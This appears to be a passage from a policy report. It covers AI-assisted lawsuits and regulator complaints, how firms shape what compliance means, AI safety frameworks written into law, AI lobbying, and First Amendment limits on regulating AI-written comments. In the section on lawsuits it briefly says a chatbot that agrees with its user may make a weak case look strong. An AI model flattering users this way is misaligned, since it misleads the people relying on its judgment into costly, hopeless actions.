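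Many of the new plaintiffs seem to be occasional litigants. In Cohen-Sasson's data, 79 percent of the AI-flagged complaints came from people who had not appeared in the sample before, compared with 70 percent of other complaints. But the newcomers are not mainly the poorest, since the share of pro se plaintiffs with a fee waiver fell from 42 to 36 percent.

### More lawsuits, few wins

AI-flagged complaints look more professional than others, but judges dismissed them more often. They contain 6.0 legal citations per 1,000 words, compared with 4.4 in the freely written complaints that Cohen-Sasson's measure did not flag. Among cases that had ended, judges dismissed 61.1 percent of the flagged ones and 53.6 percent of the others. Among cases with a clear judgment, plaintiffs won about three of the 47 flagged cases and 28 of the 333 others, too few wins to show a difference.

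Cohen-Sasson suggests several reasons for the gap. A chatbot can supply citations more easily than the specific facts a federal complaint needs. Easier drafting also lets people file weak cases they would once have dropped, and a chatbot that agrees with its user may make a weak case look strong. The gap may shrink as more of the recent cases end, because cases that judges dismiss early appear in the results first.

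Shah and Levy compared all pro se cases before and after ChatGPT and found little change in how they ended. Among cases that closed within 180 days, litigants without lawyers won less than 1 percent in both periods. Dismissals rose from about 60 to 63 percent and settlements from 20 to 23 percent. But there were so many more cases that the number of settlements rose from about 390 to more than 900 a quarter, so some people probably got money they otherwise would not have. The records don't include the amounts, and a firm may pay a small sum just to end a case.

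### Six million complaints

A complaint to a regulator takes even less effort than a lawsuit. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) forwards consumers' complaints to banks, lenders and credit bureaus, which must normally respond within 15 days. These complaints are often said to have risen fivefold. The CFPB's *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026) has the official counts.

| Year | Complaints |
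|---|---|
| 2019 | 352,400 |
| 2021 | 994,000 |
| 2023 | 1,657,600 |
| 2024 | 3,187,900 |
| 2025 | 6,635,400 |

The number quadrupled between 2023 and 2025. A fivefold rise would have to start from about 1.3 million, which is between the 2021 and 2023 counts, so the fivefold figure probably measures growth since 2022, when ChatGPT was released.

The CFPB partly blames AI, which it says helps "bad actors" flood the system with duplicate and spurious complaints. But 88 percent of the complaints in 2025 were about credit reports. These complaints had grown to more than 37 times their 2019 level, while all other complaints together had grown to about four times theirs. Easier drafting alone should have raised complaints about mortgages and bank accounts too, so some cause specific to credit reports must be involved. A CFPB statement quoted in PYMNTS's *CFPB Revises Complaint Portal After Credit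 Reporting Surge* also names credit repair companies that use complaints as a business tool, and influencers who urge followers to complain.

It is also unclear how many complaints are spurious. Companies returned about 469,800 of them in 2025 on suspicion of fraud, but a single credit bureau, which was judging complaints filed against it, returned more than 90 percent of these.

Complaints succeed more often than lawsuits. Companies reported correcting a record or giving other non-monetary relief in 37 percent of the 2025 complaints, but they paid money in less than 1 percent. The Consumer Federation of America found that complaints in Alabama rose by 106 percent after the CFPB's leadership changed, while the share that brought relief fell from 49 to 35 percent. If both figures cover the same complaints, the number of complaints that brought relief rose by almost half. But correcting one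 person's credit report doesn't change the credit bureau's methods.

The CFPB has responded by making complaints harder to file. It now tells people to go to the credit bureau first and wait 45 days, according to Banking Dive. Other governments have reacted similarly. Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026), in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, collected 84 surges in requests that officials or other credible sources linked to AI. Governments had added obstacles such as fees or access limits in 14 of them. Schmitz and colleagues warn that such obstacles mostly deter people who are poor or less used to digital services. A credit repair company can easily learn the CFPB's new procedure and wait 45 days, so it may deter the households the complaint system was built for more than the businesses that misuse it.

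### The same tools for creditors and landlords

Creditors can also use AI to sue. Georgetown Law points to studies of state courts in which corporate filers used AI, particularly to collect debts. A handful of companies bring most predatory debt lawsuits and aim to win by default, which happens when the defendant never responds. There is less evidence about AI in eviction filing, but large landlords also bring many nearly identical claims against tenants who are rarely in court.

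Suppose a company owns a $1,000 debt. It has a 70 percent chance of winning by default and usually collects half of what it wins, so it can expect to collect $350. If the court fee is $100 and preparing the case costs $300, suing loses $50. If AI cuts the preparation cost to $50, suing earns $200, and it becomes profitable to sue over thousands of small debts that weren't worth pursuing in court before.

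AI could also help the people being sued, because a short written answer is enough to prevent a default judgment. But they have to open the letter and act before the deadline, while the company's software can file suits without anyone deciding to sue a particular person. Federal records are of little use in judging which effect is larger, because state and local courts handle more than 90 percent of US cases.

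### When both sides write more

Justin Curl, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that cheaper legal work can raise the total cost of disputes if each side responds by doing more of it. If a motion (a formal request to the judge) costs $5,000 and each side files two, the total is $20,000. If AI cuts the price to $2,000 and each side files six to keep up with the other, the total rises to $24,000, and the judge has 12 motions to read instead of four. In the lottery contest described earlier, by contrast, equal savings leave total spending unchanged and produce more text.

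Court records show more activity per case, whether or not everyone has a lawyer. Shah and Levy counted the entries in each case's official record during its first 180 days. Between the years before ChatGPT and the second quarter of 2025, the average rose from 16.9 to 23.3 in pro se cases and from 18.2 to 22.5 in cases where everyone had a lawyer. The second increase means that lawyers are not just responding to AI-written filings from people without lawyers. Entries include judges' orders and scheduling notices as well as the parties' filings, so they don't measure what anyone spent. Cases also took no longer to finish, and Shah and Levy describe an arms race between litigants only as a future possibility.

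Expensive lawyers have not become cheaper. The revenue of the largest US law firms grew by 13 percent in 2025, although their billable hours hardly changed. In Zhang and colleagues' model, AI helps cheaper firms win routine work from clients who care about price. The expensive firms can then raise their prices because their remaining clients are willing to pay more. Part of this shift began before generative AI. The shift suits a company like Tarn, which can send 990 routine claims to a cheap firm and use the expensive one only for the few that could set a precedent. A household with one claim can't save money this way because it has no routine work to send elsewhere.

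### Where precedents come from

None of these records tracks changes in legal rules. The federal database records settlements and dismissals, but not whether a company settled because it feared a precedent or whether a dismissal changed the law. Most pro se cases end in a trial court, whose decisions don't bind other judges, so the extra lawsuits may have changed very few rules so far.

More lawsuits could still make it easier for a company to play for rules, meaning to litigate for favorable precedent. If 100 households sue Tarn instead of ten, Tarn has more weak cases to choose from, and it can use AI to search its files for the best one. But appeals courts often decide pro se appeals, which people bring without a lawyer, in opinions that set no precedent. More lawsuits also make it more likely that a strong case gets through, or that one household refuses every settlement offer.

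To find out which effect is larger, researchers would have to follow one company's cases on a single legal question and compare the ones it settled with the ones it took to an appeals court. They would need the confidential settlements, and usually only the company has all of them.

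## Surveys, interviews and coded opinions on organizations defining compliance

If thousands of firms respond to a vague legal duty in the same way, courts may start to accept that response as compliance. Firms can thus change what a law requires without winning a precedent or lobbying for a new statute. Lauren Edelman and other sociologists have tested this idea, called legal endogeneity, on US employment discrimination law, using surveys of employers and a large sample of court opinions. The evidence from AI regulation is newer and more limited, but some AI companies' own practices have already become legal duties.

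### From a vague law to a standard procedure

The process starts with an ambiguous law. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate by race or sex, but it doesn't define discrimination or tell employers how to prevent it. Employers therefore ask personnel managers and lawyers what to do. These advisers tend to recommend measures that outsiders can see but the statute doesn't require, such as a written policy, an equal opportunity office or an internal grievance procedure for employees' complaints.

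Symbolic compliance means adopting a structure, such as an equal opportunity office, to show respect for the law, whether or not it changes how managers treat people. The office may have a director but no power over hiring. Marshall (2005), in *Idle Rights*, found that supervisors discouraged complaints under a sexual harassment policy. Women expected skepticism and reported only the most serious conduct, so the policy covered less in practice than its text did.

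In *Legal Environments and Organizational Governance*, Edelman (1990) studied when 52 organizations adopted grievance procedures for nonunion employees. The civil rights laws of the 1960s had made arbitrary management look illegitimate, and formal procedures spread in response. Organizations adopted them sooner if they were large, close to the public sector or had a specialized personnel department. The spread slowed but did not stop when federal pressure on employers eased after 1980. The timing shows that employers were responding to the legal climate, but not whether the procedures were hollow.

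In the last stage, courts accept the structures as evidence of compliance. Edelman, Uggen and Erlanger (1999), in *The endogeneity of legal regulation*, traced this stage for grievance procedures. Personnel specialists recommended the procedures as protection against lawsuits before courts gave them much weight. Because employers followed this advice, courts gradually came to see the procedures as signs of fair treatment, which made the advice more accurate. The Supreme Court adopted part of this view in 1998, when it ruled that in some harassment cases an employer can defend itself by showing that it took reasonable care to prevent harassment and that the employee unreasonably failed to use its complaint procedure.

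### Coding a thousand opinions

To test whether judges do this, Edelman, Krieger and colleagues (2011), in *When organizations rule*, analyzed 1,024 federal employment discrimination opinions from 1965 to 1999. *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015) used the same sample and described how the team built it. They listed the opinions in a legal database by date, took every fiftieth one, and replaced any that didn't decide the merits of a discrimination claim. Law students with at least 100 hours of training then looked for 45 types of structure in each opinion, from grievance procedures to layoff plans.

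The students recorded whether the judge mentioned a structure, whether the judge thought it relevant to whether discrimination had occurred, and whether the judge deferred to it. Deference meant using the structure as evidence against discrimination in one of three ways:

- The judge never asked whether the structure worked. In one case a hospital worker had not used the grievance procedure because the personnel director had told him it would be "useless". The appeals court still counted the procedure in the employer's favor.
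- The judge called the structure adequate while describing facts that showed otherwise, such as white employees getting better treatment under a supposedly neutral rating system.
- The judge admitted that the structure was flawed and relied on it anyway. In *Leopold v. Baccarat*, the policy told the employee to report harassment to her supervisor, who was the alleged harasser, and didn't protect her from retaliation. The court ruled for the employer because "any reasonable policy will do".

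The students coded an opinion as not deferring if the judge looked even briefly at whether the structure worked. In one such case, a power company had refused to promote a woman because her husband also worked there. The judge found that the company had often ignored its rule against employing relatives when the applicant was a man, and ruled for the woman.

Deference became more common over time. In the district courts, where cases start, it appeared in 20 to 30 percent of opinions in the 1970s and 1980s and in more than 35 percent by 1999. In the appeals courts, it rose from zero before 1980 to almost 30 percent by the mid-1990s. Part of this rise could reflect more employers having a policy to show the judge. The sample also misses disputes that never led to an opinion. For example, if lawyers turned away employees who hadn't used their employer's grievance procedure, the procedure protected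 the employer without any judge considering it.

### What deference is worth to an employer

Krieger and colleagues then measured how deference related to who won, controlling for the type of claim, the court, the year and the plaintiff's characteristics. Plaintiffs won at least something in 43 percent of the opinions. The last column of the table converts the study's estimates into odds.

| How the judge treated a structure | Average number per opinion | Plaintiff's odds of winning anything, per structure |
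|---|---|---|
| Deferred to it | 0.40 | 67% lower |
| Examined it and found it adequate | 0.22 | 70% lower |
| Examined it and found it inadequate | 0.20 | About 69 times as high |

An unexamined policy was almost as useful to an employer as one that had passed scrutiny, and it was nearly twice as common. For a plaintiff who would otherwise have had a 43 percent chance of winning, a judge's deference to one structure was associated with a chance of about 20 percent.

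A judge might also decide for the employer first and mention the policy afterward to justify the ruling. Krieger and colleagues concede that written opinions can't rule this out, but they doubt that it explains everything. The link between policies and employer wins held when they compared opinions by the same judge, and it was stronger among liberal judges, who otherwise favored plaintiffs somewhat more. It was also just as strong when employers asked to win without a trial, even though judges deciding such requests aren't allowed to draw inferences against the employee. Krieger and colleagues conclude that judges often don't notice they are making an inference. This fits an experiment they cite by Kaiser and colleagues, in which white and male participants judged a company with diversity structures to be fair even when the facts showed that it had disadvantaged women or minorities.

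None of this shows how many cases judges got wrong. Some employers with unexamined policies had probably not discriminated, and some plaintiffs may never have challenged the policy. Whether a judge relied on a weak policy to reach a decision or cited it only as an afterthought matters less for legal endogeneity than for evaluating that judge. Either way, other employers can read the opinion and learn that a weak policy is enough.

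### Copied procedures can work

Good practices also spread by copying. If one employer finds a procedure that reduces discrimination and thousands of others copy it, that is a success for the law, whatever their motives. In *Working Law* (2016), Edelman argues that the structures employers create often do little to change discrimination. A review of the book, *Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019), asks when those structures might be effective.

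In 2006, Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly compared diversity efforts using data from 708 medium-sized US companies. According to Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Diversity Training Doesn’t Work*, the most effective approach was holding the company responsible for setting and meeting affirmative action goals. Training managers to be less prejudiced and mentoring women and minorities worked less well, though training did better in companies that had also made someone responsible for results.

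A copied procedure can still work. It is more likely to if somebody has to answer for a result that others can check, such as the share of managers who are women. A judge could tell whether an employer's procedure was working by asking for its promotion figures, but not by asking only whether a policy existed.

### When the paperwork costs almost nothing

Language models can write an antidiscrimination policy, a training course or an impact assessment in minutes, which should make such documents less informative. Suppose half of all employers are careful, and that 80 percent of careful employers and 40 percent of careless ones have a detailed policy. A judge who sees a policy can then infer a two-in-three chance that the employer is careful. If AI gives every employer a policy, the chance falls back to one in two, the share of careful employers overall. A judge who kept giving policies as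 much weight as before would be helping careless employers.

New York City's Local Law 144 is an early example of a law that requires a document but leaves much of its content to others. Since July 2023, employers that use certain automated tools to screen candidates for jobs or promotions have had to get a yearly independent bias audit and publish a summary of it. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025) describes software that automates much of the audit work. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino work for Eticas, which developed the software, and they identified problems with the law's data requirements and metrics while turning those rules into code.

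The audit's main figure is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. By a common rule of thumb in discrimination cases, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the law lets an audit exclude some historical data, such as a particular period, as long as the public summary discloses this. The law also leaves the auditor to decide how to get access to the algorithm and what evidence to collect.

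That freedom can change the result. Suppose a tool screens 1,000 men and 1,000 women each year. It passes 500 men each year, but 350 women in the first year and 430 in the second. The ratio of women's to men's pass rates is 0.78 over both years, but 0.86 in an audit of the second year alone. Both figures are accurate, and software can calculate every permitted version before anyone chooses which to publish.

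In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues examined how employers responded to the law. Their 155 student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and the required notices to applicants from 13. Nearly all the audits reported ratios above 0.8.

These numbers don't show that 373 employers broke the law, because the law covers only tools that play a large enough part in the decision, and the employer decides whether its tool does. An employer that concludes its recruiters have the final say may publish nothing, and an outsider can't tell whether it is exempt or evading the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Employers' discretion could also explain the high ratios, since an employer with a bad result has a reason to decide that the law doesn't apply.

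Enforcement has not cleared up the uncertainty. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the city department in charge had reviewed 32 companies and found one violation, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies. The department had received only two complaints in two years, perhaps because applicants rarely know that software rejected them.

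The New York evidence shows that employers define their own duties, but it does not show that AI made the problem worse or that courts have accepted weak audits as proof of fair hiring. The coded opinions end in 1999, long before employers could generate a policy with a chatbot. Researchers could now use language models to help code recent opinions much more cheaply than with teams of law students, though people would still have to check a sample.

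### Safety frameworks that became legal duties

Developers of the most advanced AI models adopted their own practices before laws were in place. Anthropic published a policy in September 2023 that tied stronger safeguards to more dangerous capabilities. OpenAI followed that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. That same month, 16 companies at a summit in Seoul promised to publish similar frameworks.

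California then made the practice compulsory for the largest developers. SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires them to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic endorsed the bill and pointed out that it and its main competitors already published such frameworks.

With SB 53, a legislature openly adopted the industry's practice, whereas judges in the employment cases often seem to have done so without noticing. The statute requires a framework to cover certain topics, including how the developer decides that a capability is dangerous, but it lets the developer set the threshold. A developer may also change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. If a framework bars the release of a model that scores above 50 on a hacking test, releasing one that scores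 60 would be a violation, but the developer could first raise the limit to 70. It could do so without a lobbyist, comment period or court, and so could loosen this part of its duty before it blocked a release. Public criticism might still deter the developer, and it cannot change the duties that SB 53 itself fixes, such as reporting serious safety incidents to the state.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, also builds on company frameworks. Signing is voluntary, but companies that follow the code can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Independent experts led the drafting, with input from companies, civil society and others. Under the code, developers of the most capable models are expected to write a safety framework, submit it to the EU's AI Office and define their own levels of acceptable risk.

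However, the EU code differs in part from what the companies were already doing. In April 2025 OpenAI dropped persuasion from the risks its framework tracks, saying it would address it in other ways, including by limiting the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying. The code requires signatories to always assess four risks, including harmful manipulation. OpenAI signed it, while Meta refused, objecting that it went beyond the AI Act.

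Borrowing from industry doesn't by itself meet Carpenter and Moss's test for capture, and few people outside these companies had experience testing such models. But rules modeled on existing frameworks suit the companies that already have one, and may burden newcomers more.

### How AI companies influence policy

Wei and colleagues asked 17 AI policy experts how such influence works in the United States. The experts worried mainly about ending up with no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that overemphasizes some goals at the expense of others.

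| Channel of influence | Experts who identified it, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 |
| Advocacy, including lobbying | 13 |
| Influence over academic research | 10 |
| Managing what information others have | 9 |
| Officials' regard for industry's status | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

These are counts of what experts mentioned, so they don't measure how much each channel changes policy. It is still notable that agenda-setting ranked above lobbying, because a company that persuades officials to ask whether its safety framework is good enough has already steered them away from asking whether it should build the system at all.

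Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025) that companies can use safety technology to persuade regulators. For example, a company may train a model on synthetic data to protect people's privacy, and then argue that privacy law doesn't cover the data. Companies can also present their own evaluations and alignment techniques as a reason to rely on voluntary standards that industry controls. A test that detects dangerous behavior may still help its developer avoid an outside inspection. Tran and colleagues cite this work as an example of how control over technical evidence could lead to regulatory capture. Yew and Judge base their argument on incentives and don't measure how often regulators accept such claims.

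Lobbying is easier to count because federal law requires its disclosure. Tanglis and O’Grady (2026) searched House disclosure reports for mentions of AI, autonomous vehicles and data centers. They wrote their report, *Generative Influence*, for Public Citizen, a consumer group that campaigns for AI regulation.

| | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Lobbyists who reported working on these issues | 1,332 | 3,570 |
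| Share of all federal lobbyists | 11% | 26% |
| Clients | 304 | 1,024 |
| Pairs of one lobbyist and one client | 1,672 | 6,110 |

Corporations and their trade groups accounted for 82 percent of the pairs in 2025. The US Chamber of Commerce had the most lobbyists on these issues, 91, followed by Microsoft with 63 and Meta with 55. The number of lobbyists who mentioned data centers rose from 68 to 406.

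Tanglis and O'Grady blame this surge for Congress's failure to regulate AI, but the counts can't establish that. Most issues in Congress go nowhere even without a surge of lobbying. A lobbyist who mentioned AI once also counts as much as one who worked on nothing else, and a hospital group asking Medicare to pay for AI scans counts the same as a developer opposing safety rules. Federal reports also omit lobbying in Sacramento and Brussels, where SB 53 and the EU code took shape, and influence over technical bodies, such as the committees that help decide how data centers connect to the electric grid.

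### What an agent learns from industry practice

A law-following agent has to find out what the law requires, and much of the available writing on compliance comes from people who advise companies. Suppose a company called Tarn uses software to rank job applicants in New York City and asks its agent whether it needs a bias audit. The agent finds that most large employers have published none. If it takes common practice as evidence of the law, it will tell Tarn that it doesn't need one. But if it starts with the city's rules and finds that Tarn's recruiters almost always follow the ranking, it may well tell Tarn to get an audit. An agent that reasons the first way can sincerely try to obey the law and still follow the industry's interpretation of it.

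AI could also spread that interpretation faster. Grievance procedures took decades to move from personnel journals to the Supreme Court. If thousands of employers ask the same model what a new law means, they could adopt one answer within weeks, and a judge might later take their agreement as a sign that the answer is reasonable. Nobody has yet measured whether this is happening. A shared model would be easier to correct, because a regulator could test its answers directly instead of visiting thousands of personnel departments.

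Developers could tell an agent to give statutes, court decisions and official guidance more weight than industry manuals. This would help more with new laws than where judges have already accepted the industry's view. In *Leopold*, the employer's policy conflicted with guidelines from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces discrimination law, but the court dismissed the guidelines as nonbinding. An agent that put court opinions first could have told other employers to leave similar policies alone. One that looked for a policy acceptable to both the court and the agency would have advised them to let employees report harassment to someone other than the harasser.

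## Court rulings on petitioning and the limits on restricting AI-assisted lobbying

In the United States, the First Amendment limits how far legislatures can restrict AI-assisted lobbying. It protects free speech, and its Petition Clause protects the right to ask the government for "a redress of grievances". Both protections apply to the states as well as to Congress. The Supreme Court has not ruled on petitions written with AI, so its older cases about lobbyists, letter campaigns and anonymous leaflets are the best guide to which restrictions it might allow.

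### From farm lobbyists to Citizens United

*United States v. Harriss* (1954) concerned people accused of trying to influence laws on farm prices without reporting what they spent, including the cost of getting others to write to Congress. The Court upheld the law that required these reports, but read it to cover only paid efforts to pressure members of Congress directly, including through an "artificially stimulated letter campaign." The Court reasoned that members couldn't properly judge such pressure without knowing who was paying for it.

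In *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), the Court held that antitrust law does not cover attempts to persuade the government, even deceptive ones, so truckers could not use it to sue railroads over a publicity campaign against trucks. The railroads had hired a publicity firm that passed off much of its material as the work of independent citizens and civic groups, and Pennsylvania's governor then vetoed a bill that would have allowed heavier trucks. *United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965) applied the same immunity to lobbying of executive officials. A union and large coal companies had urged the Secretary of Labor to set a higher minimum wage for certain coal suppliers, allegedly to drive small mines out of business.

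The immunity does not cover shams, in which a firm uses a government procedure itself, rather than its outcome, to harm a competitor. In *California Motor Transport v. Trucking Unlimited* (1972), large trucking firms had allegedly opposed their rivals' license applications regardless of merit, and the Court let the rivals sue. If Tarn, the invented dryer maker, had an AI agent object to everything a competitor filed, just to cause delay, it could lose its immunity. But the Court later ruled that a lawsuit is a sham only if no reasonable litigant could expect it to succeed, so a sham would be harder to prove if the agent found a plausible argument for every objection.

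The Court also held, in *McDonald v. Smith* (1985), that a petition has no more protection from libel claims than other speech. Robert McDonald had written to President Reagan accusing David Smith, a candidate for federal prosecutor, of fraud and extortion. Smith didn't get the job and sued for libel.

The Court has also found no constitutional right to have policymakers listen or respond. In *Minnesota State Board for Community Colleges v. Knight* (1984), it ruled against public college instructors outside the faculty union who wanted the same opportunity to discuss policy that Minnesota law guaranteed the union's representatives. The federal duty to consider comments on proposed rules therefore comes from a statute, which Congress could change.

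The last two rulings concern who is speaking. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Court struck down Ohio's ban on anonymous campaign literature. Ohio had fined Margaret McIntyre $100 for handing out leaflets against a school tax, some of them signed only "Concerned Parents and Tax Payers". In *Citizens United v. Federal Election Commission* (2010), a nonprofit corporation wanted to distribute a film attacking Hillary Clinton during the presidential primaries. The Court struck down limits on corporations' independent election spending by 5–4, but upheld rules that make sponsors identify themselves by 8–1. It also noted that lobbyists can be required to register "even though Congress has no power to ban lobbying itself".

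### Rulings on AI-generated political speech

Courts have recently ruled on several state laws against election deepfakes, which are realistic fake recordings of candidates or officials. California's AB 2839 banned deceptive digital media likely to harm a candidate's prospects. Christopher Kohls, who had posted a parody of a Kamala Harris advertisement that used an AI-generated voice, challenged the law in *Kohls v. Bonta*. A judge in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California blocked most of the law in October 2024 and struck it down in August 2025.

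The judge applied strict scrutiny, the hardest test for a law to pass, because the law singled out speech by subject and viewpoint. For example, it punished fakes that hurt a candidate but not fakes that helped one. Under strict scrutiny, the government must show that the law serves a compelling interest and that no less restrictive measure would work. The judge accepted that protecting elections is a compelling interest. But California could have limited the law to lies about when and where to vote, relied on existing defamation law, or answered false videos with true information.

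A court struck down a Hawaii law for similar reasons in January 2026. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down* (2026) quotes the court's finding that the law was also too vague, because it punished people for creating a "risk" of changing votes and left officials to judge that risk.

Minnesota's law is still in force because a federal appeals court refused to block it in February, finding that one challenger had waited too long and another lacked standing, the legal right to sue (Moreno, 2026, *8th Circ. Lets Stand Minn. Law Banning Election Deepfakes*). The court did not find the law constitutional. A second California law would have made platforms remove certain deepfakes, but the same judge struck it down. One issue in the state's appeal is whether a federal statute that shields platforms bars the law, according to the Hamilton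 Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta*.

### How five measures would probably fare

These predictions assume a law that applies to everyone and carries a penalty.

| Measure | Closest rulings | Probable result |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on AI-written comments | *Citizens United*, *Kohls* | Fails |
| Label for AI text | *Kohls* | Uncertain, and better if the label is short |
| Identity verification | *McIntyre* | Survives if names can stay private |
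| Penalty for using names without consent | *McDonald* | Survives if it requires knowledge |
| Disclosure of who paid | *Harriss*, *Citizens United* | Survives for substantial paid campaigns |

A government could defend a ban on AI-written comments as a rule about a tool instead of a message. A court might then apply intermediate scrutiny, which requires an important interest and a law that doesn't restrict much more speech than necessary. The ban would have trouble meeting even this test, because it would stop a resident who writes poorly from getting help and would exclude accurate technical comments. The agency could instead handle a large volume of comments by grouping similar ones. The deepfake laws targeted deception, but a person who signs an AI-written comment they agree with has not misrepresented their opinion. The government's interest is also weaker than in an election, because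 agencies don't count comments as votes.

Agencies have more freedom to set rules for their own dockets. When the government opens a forum for a particular purpose, courts usually accept reasonable rules that don't favor a viewpoint, such as page limits. Under *Knight*, Congress could probably tell agencies to ignore comments that no human had read. But the Administrative Procedure Act currently requires agencies to consider relevant comments, so the Department of Energy would take a legal risk by discarding Tarn's submission just because AI had drafted it.

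Requiring a label compels speech, which also raises First Amendment concerns. The *Kohls* court applied strict scrutiny to California's required disclaimer for parodies, which would often have filled the whole screen. A short notice might fare better in court. Belanger reported that the same judge had found a spoken disclosure not necessarily "unduly burdensome". A checkbox on a comment form burdens people even less, since it leaves the comment unchanged.

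It would still be hard to decide who must tick the box. If Tarn's engineers supply the data and a model writes most of the ninety pages, people could disagree about whether AI wrote the comment. The government would also have to show that the label helps. The experiment in which labels failed to make AI messages less persuasive would weaken its case, though officials might want labels for another reason, such as measuring how much AI text they receive.

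Identity checks conflict with *McIntyre* if they end anonymous comment. An agency could instead confirm privately that a commenter is real and publish the comment without a name. Making names public is also sometimes acceptable. In *Doe v. Reed* (2010), the Supreme Court held that Washington State could generally release the names of people who signed a referendum petition, partly because this helped detect fraud. The Court left room for exceptions where signers could show a real risk of harassment.

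The Constitution is less of an obstacle to punishing people who sign others' names without permission. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Court struck down a law against lying about military medals, but the main opinion distinguished it from laws against impersonation and false statements to officials. Federal law already makes it a crime to knowingly make a material false statement to a federal agency. Yet in 2022, Balla et al. wrote that mass, computer-generated and misattributed comments had not been found to violate federal law. A specific ban on unauthorized signatures would make the duty to get permission clearer.

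Such a penalty may not reach the company that benefits. Tarn could hire a contractor that promises to get everyone's consent, and truthfully say it knew nothing about the forgeries. New York's attorney general reached a similar conclusion about the broadband companies behind the 2017 campaign. A law could require clients to check a sample of signatures, but punishing clients for failing to check is harder to defend than punishing deliberate fraud.

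Past rulings most strongly support rules that require disclosure of who paid for lobbying. Courts usually apply exacting scrutiny to these rules, which requires a substantial link between the disclosure and an important public interest. Since *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the rules must also be narrowly tailored. The Supreme Court struck down California's requirement that charities report their major donors to the state, because the state collected far more names than it used. In 2019, a federal appeals court ruled that Missouri could not make an activist register as a lobbyist when he neither received nor spent money on lobbying.

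Federal law requires less disclosure than the Constitution probably allows. The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 doesn't make firms report what they spend on getting the public to write to officials, and comments filed in response to an agency's public notice don't count as lobbying contacts. Tarn could therefore pay for 20,000 emails to the Department of Energy without reporting the campaign under that law. *Harriss* suggests that Congress could close this gap, at least for large paid campaigns. A disclosure rule would also apply however the emails were written, so enforcing it wouldn't require detecting AI.

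### Federal and California laws on AI comments

The main federal proposal would set rules for handling AI-written comments but would not ban them. As introduced in June 2026, the U.S. House's *Comment Integrity and Management Act* (2026), or H.R. 9643, would require agencies to verify "to the greatest extent possible" whether a human submitted each electronic comment. Agencies would have to label mass comments, and could post one copy with the number of similar submissions. Within a year, each agency would also need a policy on how it treats mass comments and "computer-generated" comments, whose substance comes primarily from software.

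Verifying that a human submitted a comment doesn't establish that a human wrote it, so a Tarn employee could paste in a chatbot's text, submit it and pass the check. The bill also says that it doesn't affect how agencies consider mass comments, but it has no such provision for computer-generated ones. An agency might therefore try to give AI-written comments less weight, and a court would have to decide whether that was consistent with the duty to consider them.

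The bill advanced from committee on July 22, according to the House Oversight Committee's *Markup Wrap Up* (2026). Its sponsor, Clay Higgins, said he had amended it to address Democrats' concerns and that nobody should oppose it. But Legis1 recorded a 24–19 party-line vote, with Republicans in favor. The bill still needed to pass the full House and the Senate.

California has gone further with SB 1159, which the governor signed on September 30, 2026. The law specifies that AI systems are not "persons" or "members of the public" under the state's main laws on public records, open meetings and rulemaking. It should take effect in January 2027. LegiScan's *CA SB1159* (2026) lists no votes against the final version in either chamber.

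The practical effect of this definition is unclear. *SB 1159* (2026), a staff analysis of the bill by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, noted that agencies already do not treat AI as a person. Companies remain persons under the public records law, so Tarn's records request would still count as the company's own if an AI agent had drafted it.

Two other provisions matter more. One bans knowingly using AI to falsely represent that a real person contacted a government agency. It seems aimed at cases like the South Coast emails, but it would not cover names forged without AI, such as those on form letters copied by ordinary software. The ban's text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026), doesn't specify a penalty.

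The other provision lets people use AI for their own dealings with agencies if the volume is "reasonably consistent with ordinary participation by a natural person". The committee added this protection after the First Amendment Coalition and Oakland Privacy objected to the bill. The coalition had given the example of someone who uses AI to send records requests to many agencies for research. But a reporter who writes to all 58 California counties might still exceed ordinary participation, and the law doesn't define the limit. The courts that struck down deepfake laws objected to similar vagueness.

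SB 1159 also lets agencies check for AI with tools that another state law requires large AI developers to provide. According to the Assembly committee's June description of that law, the tools detect AI-generated audio, images and video, so they would be of little use for detecting AI-written emails.

California's older bot law, in effect since 2019, bans using a bot to mislead someone in California about its artificial identity in order to sell something or influence a vote in an election. A regulatory board's vote is not an election, so the law would not ordinarily cover a bot that lobbied the board.

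Public Citizen, which is very critical of corporate influence, doesn't want to stop people from using AI to write or edit comments (Skerry 2026, *Don't Believe the Hype*). It wants better ways to identify fraudulent comments, and advises advocates to avoid vendors that generate comments with AI until more is known.

### Whether lobbying is petitioning

Lawyers usually assume that the Constitution strongly protects lobbying, on the view that a lobbyist helps a client petition the government much as a lawyer helps a client speak in court. Nicholas Allard's *Lobbying Is an Honorable Profession* (2008) defends this view. On this view, an AI agent that drafts Tarn's letters is another means of exercising Tarn's right to petition. Some scholars question whether the Constitution protects lobbying this strongly.

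Maggie Blackhawk disagreed in *Lobbying and the Petition Clause* (2016), published under the name Maggie McKinley. She argued that the Supreme Court has never decided whether the clause protects lobbying. For much of US history, petitioning was a formal and public process. Congress received petitions from people who couldn't vote, including women, and considered them using the same procedure as for petitions from the powerful. Modern lobbying depends on private access, which legislators grant to some people and not others. Blackhawk concluded that this system violates the right to petition.

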